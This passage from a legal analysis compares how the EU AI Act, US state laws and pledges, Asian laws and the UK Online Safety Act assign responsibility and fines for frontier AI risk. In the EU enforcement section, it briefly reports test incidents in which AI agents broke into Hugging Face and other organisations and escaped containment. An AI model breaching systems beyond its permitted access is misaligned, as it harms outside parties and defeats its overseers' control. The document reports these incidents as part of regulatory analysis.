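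### Is poor allocation a breach of Article 55?

The Commission doesn't have to request measures before it imposes a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* text covers any provider that intentionally or negligently "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". In their ordinary meaning, those provisions include Article 55, and a recital cited in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* supports using fines to enforce model providers' obligations. Whether the Commission can fine a company without an independent monitor therefore depends largely on whether the company has failed to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55* text.

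The company has arguably breached the duty. The duty concerns what the company does, so the Commission need not wait until criminals shut down a hospital. If the only person who judges the tests also wants the model released, the company's assessment is unreliable even when it is correct. The company also signed a Code that treats independent monitoring as part of managing systemic risk, so it would be harder to argue that the monitor was unimportant. The signature also helps to prove negligence, because it shows that the company knew about the safeguard and promised to keep it before dropping it.

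The first argument against is that the legislators wrote a duty to allocate responsibility into Article 17, for high-risk systems, but not into Article 55. The company could also produce extensive, careful test results and ask what part of the risk it had failed to assess. It could add that a company can be outside the safe harbour without having broken even the Code.

EU law also requires a clear legal basis for penalties. A developer fined for leaving vacant a job that the Act never mentions would have good reason to challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase any fine imposed under Article 101.

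The case against a fine is stronger if the company's only fault is poor allocation of responsibility. The Commission is much more likely to succeed if it can connect the lack of a monitor to a defect in the assessment. Suppose the company planned ten days of cyberattack tests and ran four, and nobody outside research asked why. The inadequate assessment would then breach Article 55, and the lack of a monitor would help explain how the breach happened and why the company was negligent.

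The Code can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. This is presumably meant to favour companies that keep their commitments, so a company that broke its commitment to assign responsibility would have less reason to expect leniency.

### What a company outside the Code must show

The AI Office cannot enforce Commitment 8 against Meta or any other company that has not signed the code. But under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

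Such a company might show that an independent laboratory assesses every model and can block its release. That could be safer than having a chief risk officer whose advice the company ignores. The company would still have to explain the arrangement and provide evidence that it works.

In practice, the Code is likely to be the standard of comparison even for companies that have not signed it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in a code and explain the gaps, and they warn that these companies may receive more requests for information. Based on the first such requests, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, believes the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

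A signatory that fails Commitment 8 could presumably use the same defence and argue that its arrangement still satisfies Article 55. This is another reason to doubt that the Commission could fine a company solely for allocating responsibility poorly.

### How large could the fine be?

To pursue a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the documents the findings rely on and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years begin when the breach ends. Each information request restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time a case spends before the Court. The Commission could therefore still fine a company that went three years without a monitor, even if it noticed the breach late.

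The maximum fine is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = max(3% × annual worldwide turnover, €15 million)

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is therefore €1.5 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is, although any fine must also be proportionate.

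Article 101 does not specify whether the turnover of the provider's corporate group counts when setting the maximum fine. This could make a large difference for a provider such as OpenAI Ireland. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €1.5 billion if the group's does. EU competition law generally counts the whole group when a parent company controls the subsidiary, and the Commission would presumably want to do the same here.

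Under these provisions, the Commission can fine only the provider. It cannot penalise the head of research who monitored her own work, the chief executive who gave her the second job or the directors who did not object. The company decides whether they lose their bonuses or jobs.

For models that were on the market before August 2025, the AI Office's full powers begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. If the invented company sold only these older models, it would have another year to appoint a chief risk officer.

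### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office had been discussing the Code with signatories before the Office's enforcement powers began. The signatory taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring models after release, the copyright chapter's rules on web crawlers, and "marginal risk" clauses. These clauses let a company release a riskier model because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. The AI Office accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements on evidence and procedure.

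This is the closest the meeting is known to have come to discussing Commitment 8, because a strict procedure normally sets out who must approve the decision, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does for a similar case. But the meeting's reported topics did not include the allocation of responsibility.

The first formal information requests followed in August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to the news site Arab48, some of these companies were Chinese.

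It is unclear how many of these companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq reports that the more than 30 companies were those that had not published summaries of their training data, and that a separate set of requests covered safety and security. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety requests covered how companies prevent the theft of their models, what access they give to outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The published accounts do not include a question about who is responsible for following up the recommendations.

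Article 101 expressly allows fines for failing to comply with the requests, even though their title was "Simple request for information". A "simple" request is voluntary for some AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but Article 91 has no voluntary version for models.

The later requests concerned particular incidents. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was talking to both companies by the end of July, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that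 the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to the same summary. One reason for doubt is that they happened during testing, before or apart from any sale to customers. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that come from a model's development.

Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described information requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations were also possible.

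The scientific panel contributed to the AI Office's questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Answers to the last question could include information relevant to Commitment 8. For example, a company that had moved the approval of tests from its research department to a risk officer would have good reason to mention it. But a company could also answer the question completely by describing new software controls, without identifying anyone responsible for them.

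None of the requests publicly described up to early December 2026 expressly concerned Commitment 8. The panel's meeting on 23 November didn't either. The experts there planned work on model evaluations and on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The full requests are not public, so the AI Office may have asked about responsibility in them. It also has good reasons to deal with escaped agents first. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

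Three civil society groups want the EU to verify more of what companies report, because they think the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they call on the Commission to use its full range of powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Their complaint applies especially to Commitment 8. The AI Office can test a model to check a company's claims about it, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to inspect the company's offices or interview its staff. To find out whether a monitor is really independent, it has to rely on documents, the company's answers and whistleblowers.

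## What do laws and pledges outside the EU ask of frontier developers?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to put senior staff in charge of compliance. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general. The governor vetoed the bill. The laws that California and New York have since adopted mostly require large developers to describe their internal governance, and the fines apply to the company. The voluntary pledges of late 2026 contain more detail about committees and auditors but no penalties. China can fine individual managers, but for network security failures rather than for releasing a dangerous model.

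### From "senior personnel" to "governance practices"

The American state laws cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical harm", which are similar to systemic risk but narrower. California's current law, SB 53, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| Text | Whom the developer must designate | Who learns the name | Maximum civil penalty for the developer |
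|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Senior personnel responsible for compliance; the chief technology officer or someone more senior signs a yearly statement | The attorney general learns who signed; an outside auditor reviews the designation of senior personnel | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% for later violations |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody; the developer describes its governance practices | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to publish it | $1 million per violation |
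| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | The text does not require a name | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody; the developer describes its governance practices | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to publish it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

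SB 1047 came closest to making an identifiable person answer for a model. It required "senior personnel" to make sure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol, and to monitor and report on its implementation. The bill did not require senior personnel to be independent of research. The head of research at the invented 2,000-person company, who took over safety when the chief risk officer resigned, could therefore have held this post too.

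The yearly statement was probably the stronger provision, because the officer who signed it had to describe how he or she had checked the company's compliance, including which documents and tests supported the conclusion. An officer who had read only half a page on the test results would have had to say so in the statement.

Earlier versions of the bill required companies to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so a person who knowingly signed a false certificate could have been prosecuted. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the criminal penalty in August 2024 after the industry objected. The final bill therefore required a named person to sign but set no special penalty for that person. Even the company's fine depended on a violation that caused harm, such as death or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that only failed to designate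 someone would have faced less risk of a penalty.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not base the veto on the designation of senior personnel or the officer's signature, but the legislature left both out of the law he signed a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law.

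### What California can enforce

SB 53 is largely a disclosure law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must disclose their governance and risk mitigation practices in a published framework. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must describe how it uses "internal governance practices" to make sure that it carries out its procedures for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to mention any job titles.

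*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, notes that developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it.

Suppose the invented company promises in its framework that an executive from outside research will review every model before release. If the chief risk officer leaves and the head of research reviews the next model herself, the company breaks Californian law. California can penalize the company more directly than the EU can, because the Commission would first have to link the vacancy to a breach of Article 55. If the company had promised only "appropriate internal review", it would probably have done nothing wrong.

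So a company that makes a precise promise risks a penalty that it could avoid by making a vague one. This may be one reason why OpenAI's published section on responsibility is so short. But the incentive is not very strong, because a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and negligible for the largest developers. Still, penalties for several violations would add up, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit from the attorney general might harm the company more than the penalty.

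The law's whistleblower rules do more to get information to particular people. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists extended whistleblower protection among the law's main elements. The protection covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share their reports with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

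If one of the departed chief risk officer's staff reports that nobody independent is checking the tests, the directors should hear about it within three months. For a Delaware company, that report could matter more than the $1 million, because it is good evidence that the directors knew about the problem.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required each large developer to write a safety protocol and publish it with redactions. A short clause, much like the one in California's vetoed bill, required the protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. The clause did not define seniority or require the developer to tell anyone when the post changed hands, and a job title would probably have satisfied it.

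Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53 and omits the original reference to "senior personnel". Developers must instead describe their governance practices, as in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation is a tenth of what the legislature first approved.

New York added a registration requirement, under which large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The statement mainly covers the company itself, such as its legal identity and owners. This helps identify which company in a group is responsible, which the EU's rules leave rather open, but not who inside that company is. Even a contact person named in such a filing would only handle correspondence. The department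 already has a stricter model in its cybersecurity rules, which require banks to designate a chief information security officer and require that officer and the bank's highest-ranking executive to sign a yearly compliance filing.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires independent audits. An audit can reveal that nobody is in charge of a risk, although it does not assign anyone to it. For example, an auditor who asks to interview the person who approved the cyberattack tests will find out if the post is vacant or if that person also designed the tests. Whether the state or the public learns this depends on what the auditor must report and to whom.

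### No federal duty

Congress has not required AI developers to assign responsibility for systemic risk to named people. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete.

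The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also penalise companies rather than their officers. It would fine developers at least $1 million a day, far more than the state penalties, for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme.

The debate was reviving by December 2026, ahead of a new Congress under Democratic control. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic and OpenAI had just set out their views on regulation and that Bill Gates had sent Congress a seven-point plan. Gates wants a standalone AI regulator, compulsory safety disclosures and rules for major developers. If Congress gave it the power, such a regulator could require developers to name the people responsible for systemic risk, but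 none of the parts of the plan that LaCasse describes would place a duty on individual executives.

### The White House commitment

The most specific American text on internal responsibility is a voluntary one-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia).

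The document therefore has names on it, but they belong to the people who made the promise on behalf of their companies. It does not make any of them, or anyone else, personally responsible for keeping it. It has four layers:

1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
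2. It must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. It designates an independent committee of the board to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive their reports and those of the auditors, and ensure that the company deals with the problems they find.

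National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that this structure, which runs from management's controls through internal and external testing to the board, is familiar in regulated industries. It is also close to the EU's division into ownership, monitoring, assurance and oversight.

The American text is stricter than the Code on two points. It requires every company to have an external auditor, while the Code requires external assurance only "as appropriate". It also requires the overseer to be an independent board committee, while the Code accepts other suitable independent bodies too. OpenAI's Irish board, for example, may not meet the American requirement for an overseer, though the OpenAI Foundation's committee might.

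The largest gap is in risk ownership. The first layer requires controls but doesn't say which executive must operate them, and it doesn't make the executives who run research and product development responsible for the risks they create. A company could assign all responsibility for these risks to a safety department, which the EU's safe harbour does not allow.

The second layer also gives one team two jobs, checking the controls and ensuring that the company fixes them, so the team will sometimes check its own repairs. The commitment requires the company to empower the team, which sounds stronger than the EU's wording, but it does not keep the team separate from research. The invented company's testers could serve as the internal team even if they report to the head of research. The external auditor may notice the conflict, but only if the auditor's instructions cover it.

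The accord leaves those instructions to the company. It does not define who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, according to the National Law Review. The company chooses and pays the auditor. PYMNTS notes that the company does not have to publish the results, so outsiders may learn only that it passed.

The commitment matters most for Meta, which has not signed the EU Code. Meta has now publicly promised to have an independent committee and an outside auditor, though Zuckerberg's votes still let him decide who sits on the board.

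### The first deadlines

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 to agree on deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They were also to announce by then how they would put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX attended as xAI's owner.

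The board committee's deadline is the least firm, because the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them.

The order of the deadlines is also slightly awkward. If the auditor starts in December and the committee first meets in late January, the executives will probably have chosen the auditor who is supposed to check their work. The committee could change the contract or replace the auditor, but new committees rarely start by dismissing someone.

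Executives could be personally liable even under a voluntary accord, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully give the executive branch a materially false statement on a matter within its jurisdiction. An executive who told the task force that the company had hired an auditor, knowing that it had not, could be prosecuted, although a defence lawyer would ask whether a voluntary pledge falls within the task force's jurisdiction. It would not be an offence to miss the deadline and admit it.

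### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a broken promise?

The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The Cato Institute suggests that because the commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break them. This is plausible, but it would work better for some kinds of broken promise than for others.

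Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law had required those specific terms.

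Suppose the invented company had signed the accord and advertised its models to hospitals as "independently audited under the White House accord" without ever hiring an auditor. That would be an easy case, because the claim is false and could well lead a hospital to choose that supplier.

If a company never mentions the accord to customers and fails to set up the board committee, the FTC would have to argue that the signed document was itself a claim to consumers and that they cared about it. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) quotes the companies' statement that each of them is "committed to doing this". That wording helps the FTC, as does the declaration's mention of building trust with customers and the public. But most chatbot users have never heard of the accord. The company could also say that it meant to keep the promise when it signed, and the phrase "will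 aim to" makes this defence easier.

The hardest case is a company whose internal team reports to the head of research. The company has arguably kept its promise, because the accord does not require the team to be independent of the head of research. The FTC can hold the company to what it promised but can't easily make it do more.

A first case would also probably not produce a fine, because the FTC usually responds to an ordinary first violation of Section 5 by obtaining an order governing the company's future conduct. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main legal means of recovering money for consumers. Large penalties come when a company breaks such an order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order.

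A company's broken promise can lead to duties for a particular person, as it did in the 2019 settlement. Zuckerberg and compliance officers designated by Facebook had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its new privacy programme. The FTC warned that a false certification would expose them to individual civil and criminal penalties. In a later case against the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the FTC's order also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, personally. If he moves to a senior post at another company that collects data on more than a set number of people, he must ensure that it has an information security programme.

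An FTC order could therefore make a named officer at an AI developer personally accountable, which neither SB 53 nor the accord does, but only after the company had broken a promise and the FTC had decided to act. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI. He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, none of which is an obvious choice to investigate whether a company has failed to set up a board committee.

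The Cato Institute worries that the government might punish companies too freely. The document doesn't specify which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the government could respond with export controls instead of fines. This is a fair objection to the drafting, because a company that doesn't know what it will be punished for can't tell its managers what they are responsible for.

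The accord might also carry some weight in private lawsuits. If a model harms someone and the victim sues for negligence, a court could treat the four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does, perhaps even if the developer being sued never signed the accord. The companies wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

### The Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

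The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is closer to the EU's wording. In the text reproduced by the Government of the Netherlands (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers commit to working on "a clear governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight". This wording fairly summarises Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the Code, but the commitment is weaker because developers promise only to work on such a structure.

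The declaration also recognises the importance of reporting lines that protect a company's own researchers, and the governments that signed it commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Policymakers acknowledge that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. None of these statements names an individual or carries a penalty.

Nine companies signed the declaration, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These four had already signed the EU Code, so the declaration adds little to what they had promised about responsibility. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The governments that signed include France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

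The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, came from a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation coordinated the drafting. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and describes the principles' legal force as unclear.

Two of the ten principles reported in ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) concern responsibility. One is that power brings responsibility and must be accountable, whether individuals, companies or states hold it. The other is that humans remain responsible when fundamental matters are at stake, such as decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty.

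Unlike most of these pledges, the first principle mentions individuals, but it doesn't specify which ones or to whom they must account. The second would stop a court from leaving a verdict to a machine, but it doesn't specify who at a developer should approve a test of cyberattack capability. These gaps are hardly drafting failures, because the document expressly does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

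UA.News' *Техногіганти погодили 10 принципів розвитку ШІ*, relaying a BBC report, says that John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, stressed the need to identify who is responsible at every stage of an AI system's life, from design through testing to monitoring. He was commenting on the ten principles, and a company could sign all of them without identifying who is responsible at each stage.

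### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to model developers. Companies whose systems exceed a training computation threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a risk management system for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. These requirements resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, and likewise do not specify who in the company must carry them out.

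The act requires some large foreign companies without a Korean address to designate a domestic representative and report the designation to the ministry. The representative handles communication and paperwork, but if it breaks the rules, the law treats the breach as the foreign company's own. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A manager would notice a fine of that size if they had to pay it personally, but it falls on the company. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

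China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, is different because it lets the authorities fine individuals. It also requires network operators, including companies that provide services online, to determine who is in charge of cybersecurity. If an operator neglects its security duties and harm follows, or if it refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can fine the company and the managers and other staff who were directly responsible. For the most serious consequences, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for an individual.

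After a breach, the authorities penalize whoever they decide was directly responsible. That could be the person designated as in charge of cybersecurity, the engineer who switched off a safeguard or the executive who told the engineer to do it. A company therefore can't choose a junior employee in advance to take the blame, but the problem of many hands returns, because it is hard to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a failure.

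A developer that offers a chatbot online in China is a network operator, so the law applies to its managers. These fines are for breaches of network security duties, so managers can be fined if the developer lets intruders into its servers. The provisions do not clearly apply if the servers are secure but the model gives a customer competent help with a biological weapon. The 2025 amendments added an article on AI that requires the state to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but it gives developers no specific duty that a manager could be fined for neglecting.

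## When can a named manager be prosecuted under the UK Online Safety Act?

A named manager commits a crime under the *Online Safety Act 2023* if her company withholds information the regulator has formally demanded, or gives false information, and she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Being named does not make her liable for the harm the regulator was asking about. The Act covers only certain internet services, such as social media and search engines, so it does not apply to much of what an AI developer does.

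### From the notice to the offence

The regulator is Ofcom, which also oversees British broadcasting and telecoms. It can send an information notice to anyone who appears to have information that it needs for its online safety work. If the recipient is a company that provides a regulated service, section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand a name as well. The process has four steps:

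1. Ofcom's notice states what information it wants, why, and by when. It may require the company to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure compliance.
2. The company chooses this person, tells her, and gives her name in its response. The notice has to explain what could happen to her if the company fails to comply.
3. The company commits an offence under section 109. It might fail to comply with the notice, knowingly or recklessly give information that is false in a material respect, deliberately encrypt information so that Ofcom can't understand it, or suppress, alter or destroy information to keep it from Ofcom.
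4. The named manager commits a matching offence under section 110 if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence.

A named manager's liability depends on the company's. Under section 109, a company that misses the deadline has a defence if it could not reasonably have complied in time and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. If that defence succeeds, the manager has not committed an offence either.

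To count as a "senior manager", a person must play a significant role in deciding how the company manages its compliance with the Act for the service in question, or in actually managing that compliance. A head of UK compliance could qualify even if she has never met a director, while a head of research who trains the models probably would not unless she also handled compliance. The company can therefore choose someone fairly junior, as long as that person can get the information from colleagues.

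Section 110 gives the manager three defences. If the company failed to comply with the notice, she can show that she was a senior manager for too short a time after it was given to prevent the failure. If the company lied, or encrypted or destroyed information, she can show that she was not a senior manager when it did so. She also has a defence to any of the offences if she did not know the company had named her.

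The maximum penalty depends on the offence. Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), sent to the message board 4chan, lists a fine as the penalty for failing to comply. Giving false information, or encrypting or destroying information, carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. So a manager who did too little to stop her company from lying to Ofcom could go to prison. Ofcom can also fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, without going to a criminal court.

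### An invented notice

Suppose the invented developer with 2,000 staff runs a chatbot that searches the web, and Ofcom wants to know whether it helps people find images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom asks for a senior manager's name within a week, and for the company's risk assessment and test results within four weeks. The company names its head of product. She emails the engineers once, gets no reply, and goes on holiday. The company does not send Ofcom the risk assessment or test results by the four-week deadline.

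The company has committed an offence, and she very probably has too. She could have chased the engineers for the results, asked the chief executive to intervene, or asked Ofcom for more time. In its notice to 4chan, Ofcom gives the unexpected absence of a key employee as a good reason for an extension, but a planned holiday isn't unexpected. If she had done all this and the chief executive had told the engineers to withhold the results, she would have a good case that she took all reasonable steps.

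Section 110 applies only to a manager whom the company named in its response to Ofcom's notice. If the company ignores the notice, nobody can commit the section 110 offence. The company can still face a fine or prosecution, but the provision is least effective against the companies least willing to cooperate. Parliament could have avoided this by letting Ofcom choose the manager if the company failed to.

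A manager may still be at risk of prosecution after a more cooperative company has replied to a notice. Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* treats answers to clarification questions as part of the response to the original notice, so Ofcom can take action over them too. The offences don't apply to informal requests, but Ofcom generally expects to use its formal powers to confirm voluntary information before relying on it for certain purposes, such as a decision against a company.

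The liability is narrow even when the law works as intended. Suppose the named manager is the head of product, and she sends Ofcom every document on time. The documents show that the company released a chatbot even though it readily found abuse images in tests. She has done all that section 110 requires. Ofcom can take action against the company over the release, but being named in the response doesn't make her liable for it.

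Accurate information is still worth protecting, because a regulator can enforce little without it. The EU can fine only the company for false answers.

### Officers and Ofcom's orders

Prosecutors can also charge people whom nobody has named. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, if a company commits an offence with an officer's consent or connivance, or because of an officer's neglect, the officer commits the offence too. Consent means agreeing to the offence, connivance means knowing about it and letting it happen, and neglect means failing in a duty to prevent it. In the invented case, the chief executive who told the engineers to withhold the test results would be an obvious candidate for prosecution.

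British courts have sometimes read clauses on the criminal liability of company officers narrowly. In *R v Boal* (1992), the assistant general manager of Foyles, a London bookshop, was convicted of fire safety offences after being in charge while his superior was on holiday. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the clause was aimed at people who decide a company's policy, not those who run a shop from day to day. Section 103 of the Online Safety Act expressly covers people who manage compliance, so naming a manager can expose someone too junior to count as an officer to prosecution. Being named also makes it harder for the manager to argue that someone else was responsible.

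Officers' liability matters most for the offence in section 138, which comes closer to punishing people for harm. If Ofcom finds that a company has breached a safety duty, it can issue a "confirmation decision" ordering the company to take particular steps. A company that fails without reasonable excuse to carry out certain orders on child safety commits an offence, and an officer who consented, connived or was neglectful can go to prison for up to two years.

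Even here, the offence is disobeying an order from Ofcom. A company that exposed thousands of children to harmful material but then did everything Ofcom ordered would not have committed this offence, though Ofcom could still fine it for the original breach.

In 2026 Parliament extended the offence to orders about intimate images. The amendment again requires a breach of a confirmation decision "without reasonable excuse" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) reports that the amendment accompanies a new duty for user-to-user and search services to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours.

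The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* can also make a company criminally liable for an offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting for it. This helps prosecutors who can prove what a manager did but would struggle to show that the company itself had a guilty state of mind.

### The 2023 amendment on child safety

The government originally planned to make managers criminally liable only for information offences. In December 2021, a joint committee of Parliament recommended that each company designate a "Safety Controller", on the board or reporting to it, who would be liable for repeated and systemic failings that put users at significant risk of serious harm. The government rejected this recommendation.

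In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs, led by Miriam Cates and Bill Cash, backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable if their companies breached the child safety duties. Labour supported it too, so the government faced defeat and promised its own amendment, modelled on a recent Irish law. The House of Lords added the government's version to the bill later that year, and it became part of section 138.

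The most serious objection to the MPs' amendment was that it was too vague for criminal law. The Act requires companies to take "proportionate" measures to protect children, and reasonable people disagree about what that means. A manager could have gone to prison for a judgment that seemed sensible when she made it. The government's version largely answers this objection, because no one can commit the offence until a confirmation decision has set out what the company must do.

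Critics also feared that managers would remove lawful posts to avoid prosecution. The final version also reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because an order from Ofcom may leave room for judgment. Technology companies added that the threat of prison would discourage executives from working in Britain. Supporters, including the children's charity NSPCC, replied that managers in finance and construction already faced personal liability and that people still took those jobs.

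Under the compromise, a company can neglect children's safety for years, wait for Ofcom to investigate, and comply at the last moment without any manager having committed a crime under section 138. The MPs' amendment would have covered those years of neglect. But it would probably have produced few convictions, because the offence depended on a contested view of what was proportionate, so narrowing it may not have made much practical difference.

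### The accountable individual in Ofcom's codes

Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways to meet the Act's safety duties, include a separate measure on naming a responsible person that applies before anything has gone wrong. A company that follows the recommendations is treated as having complied with the relevant duty. If it takes a different approach, it must be able to show that its own measures are good enough. This resembles the safe harbour in the EU Code.

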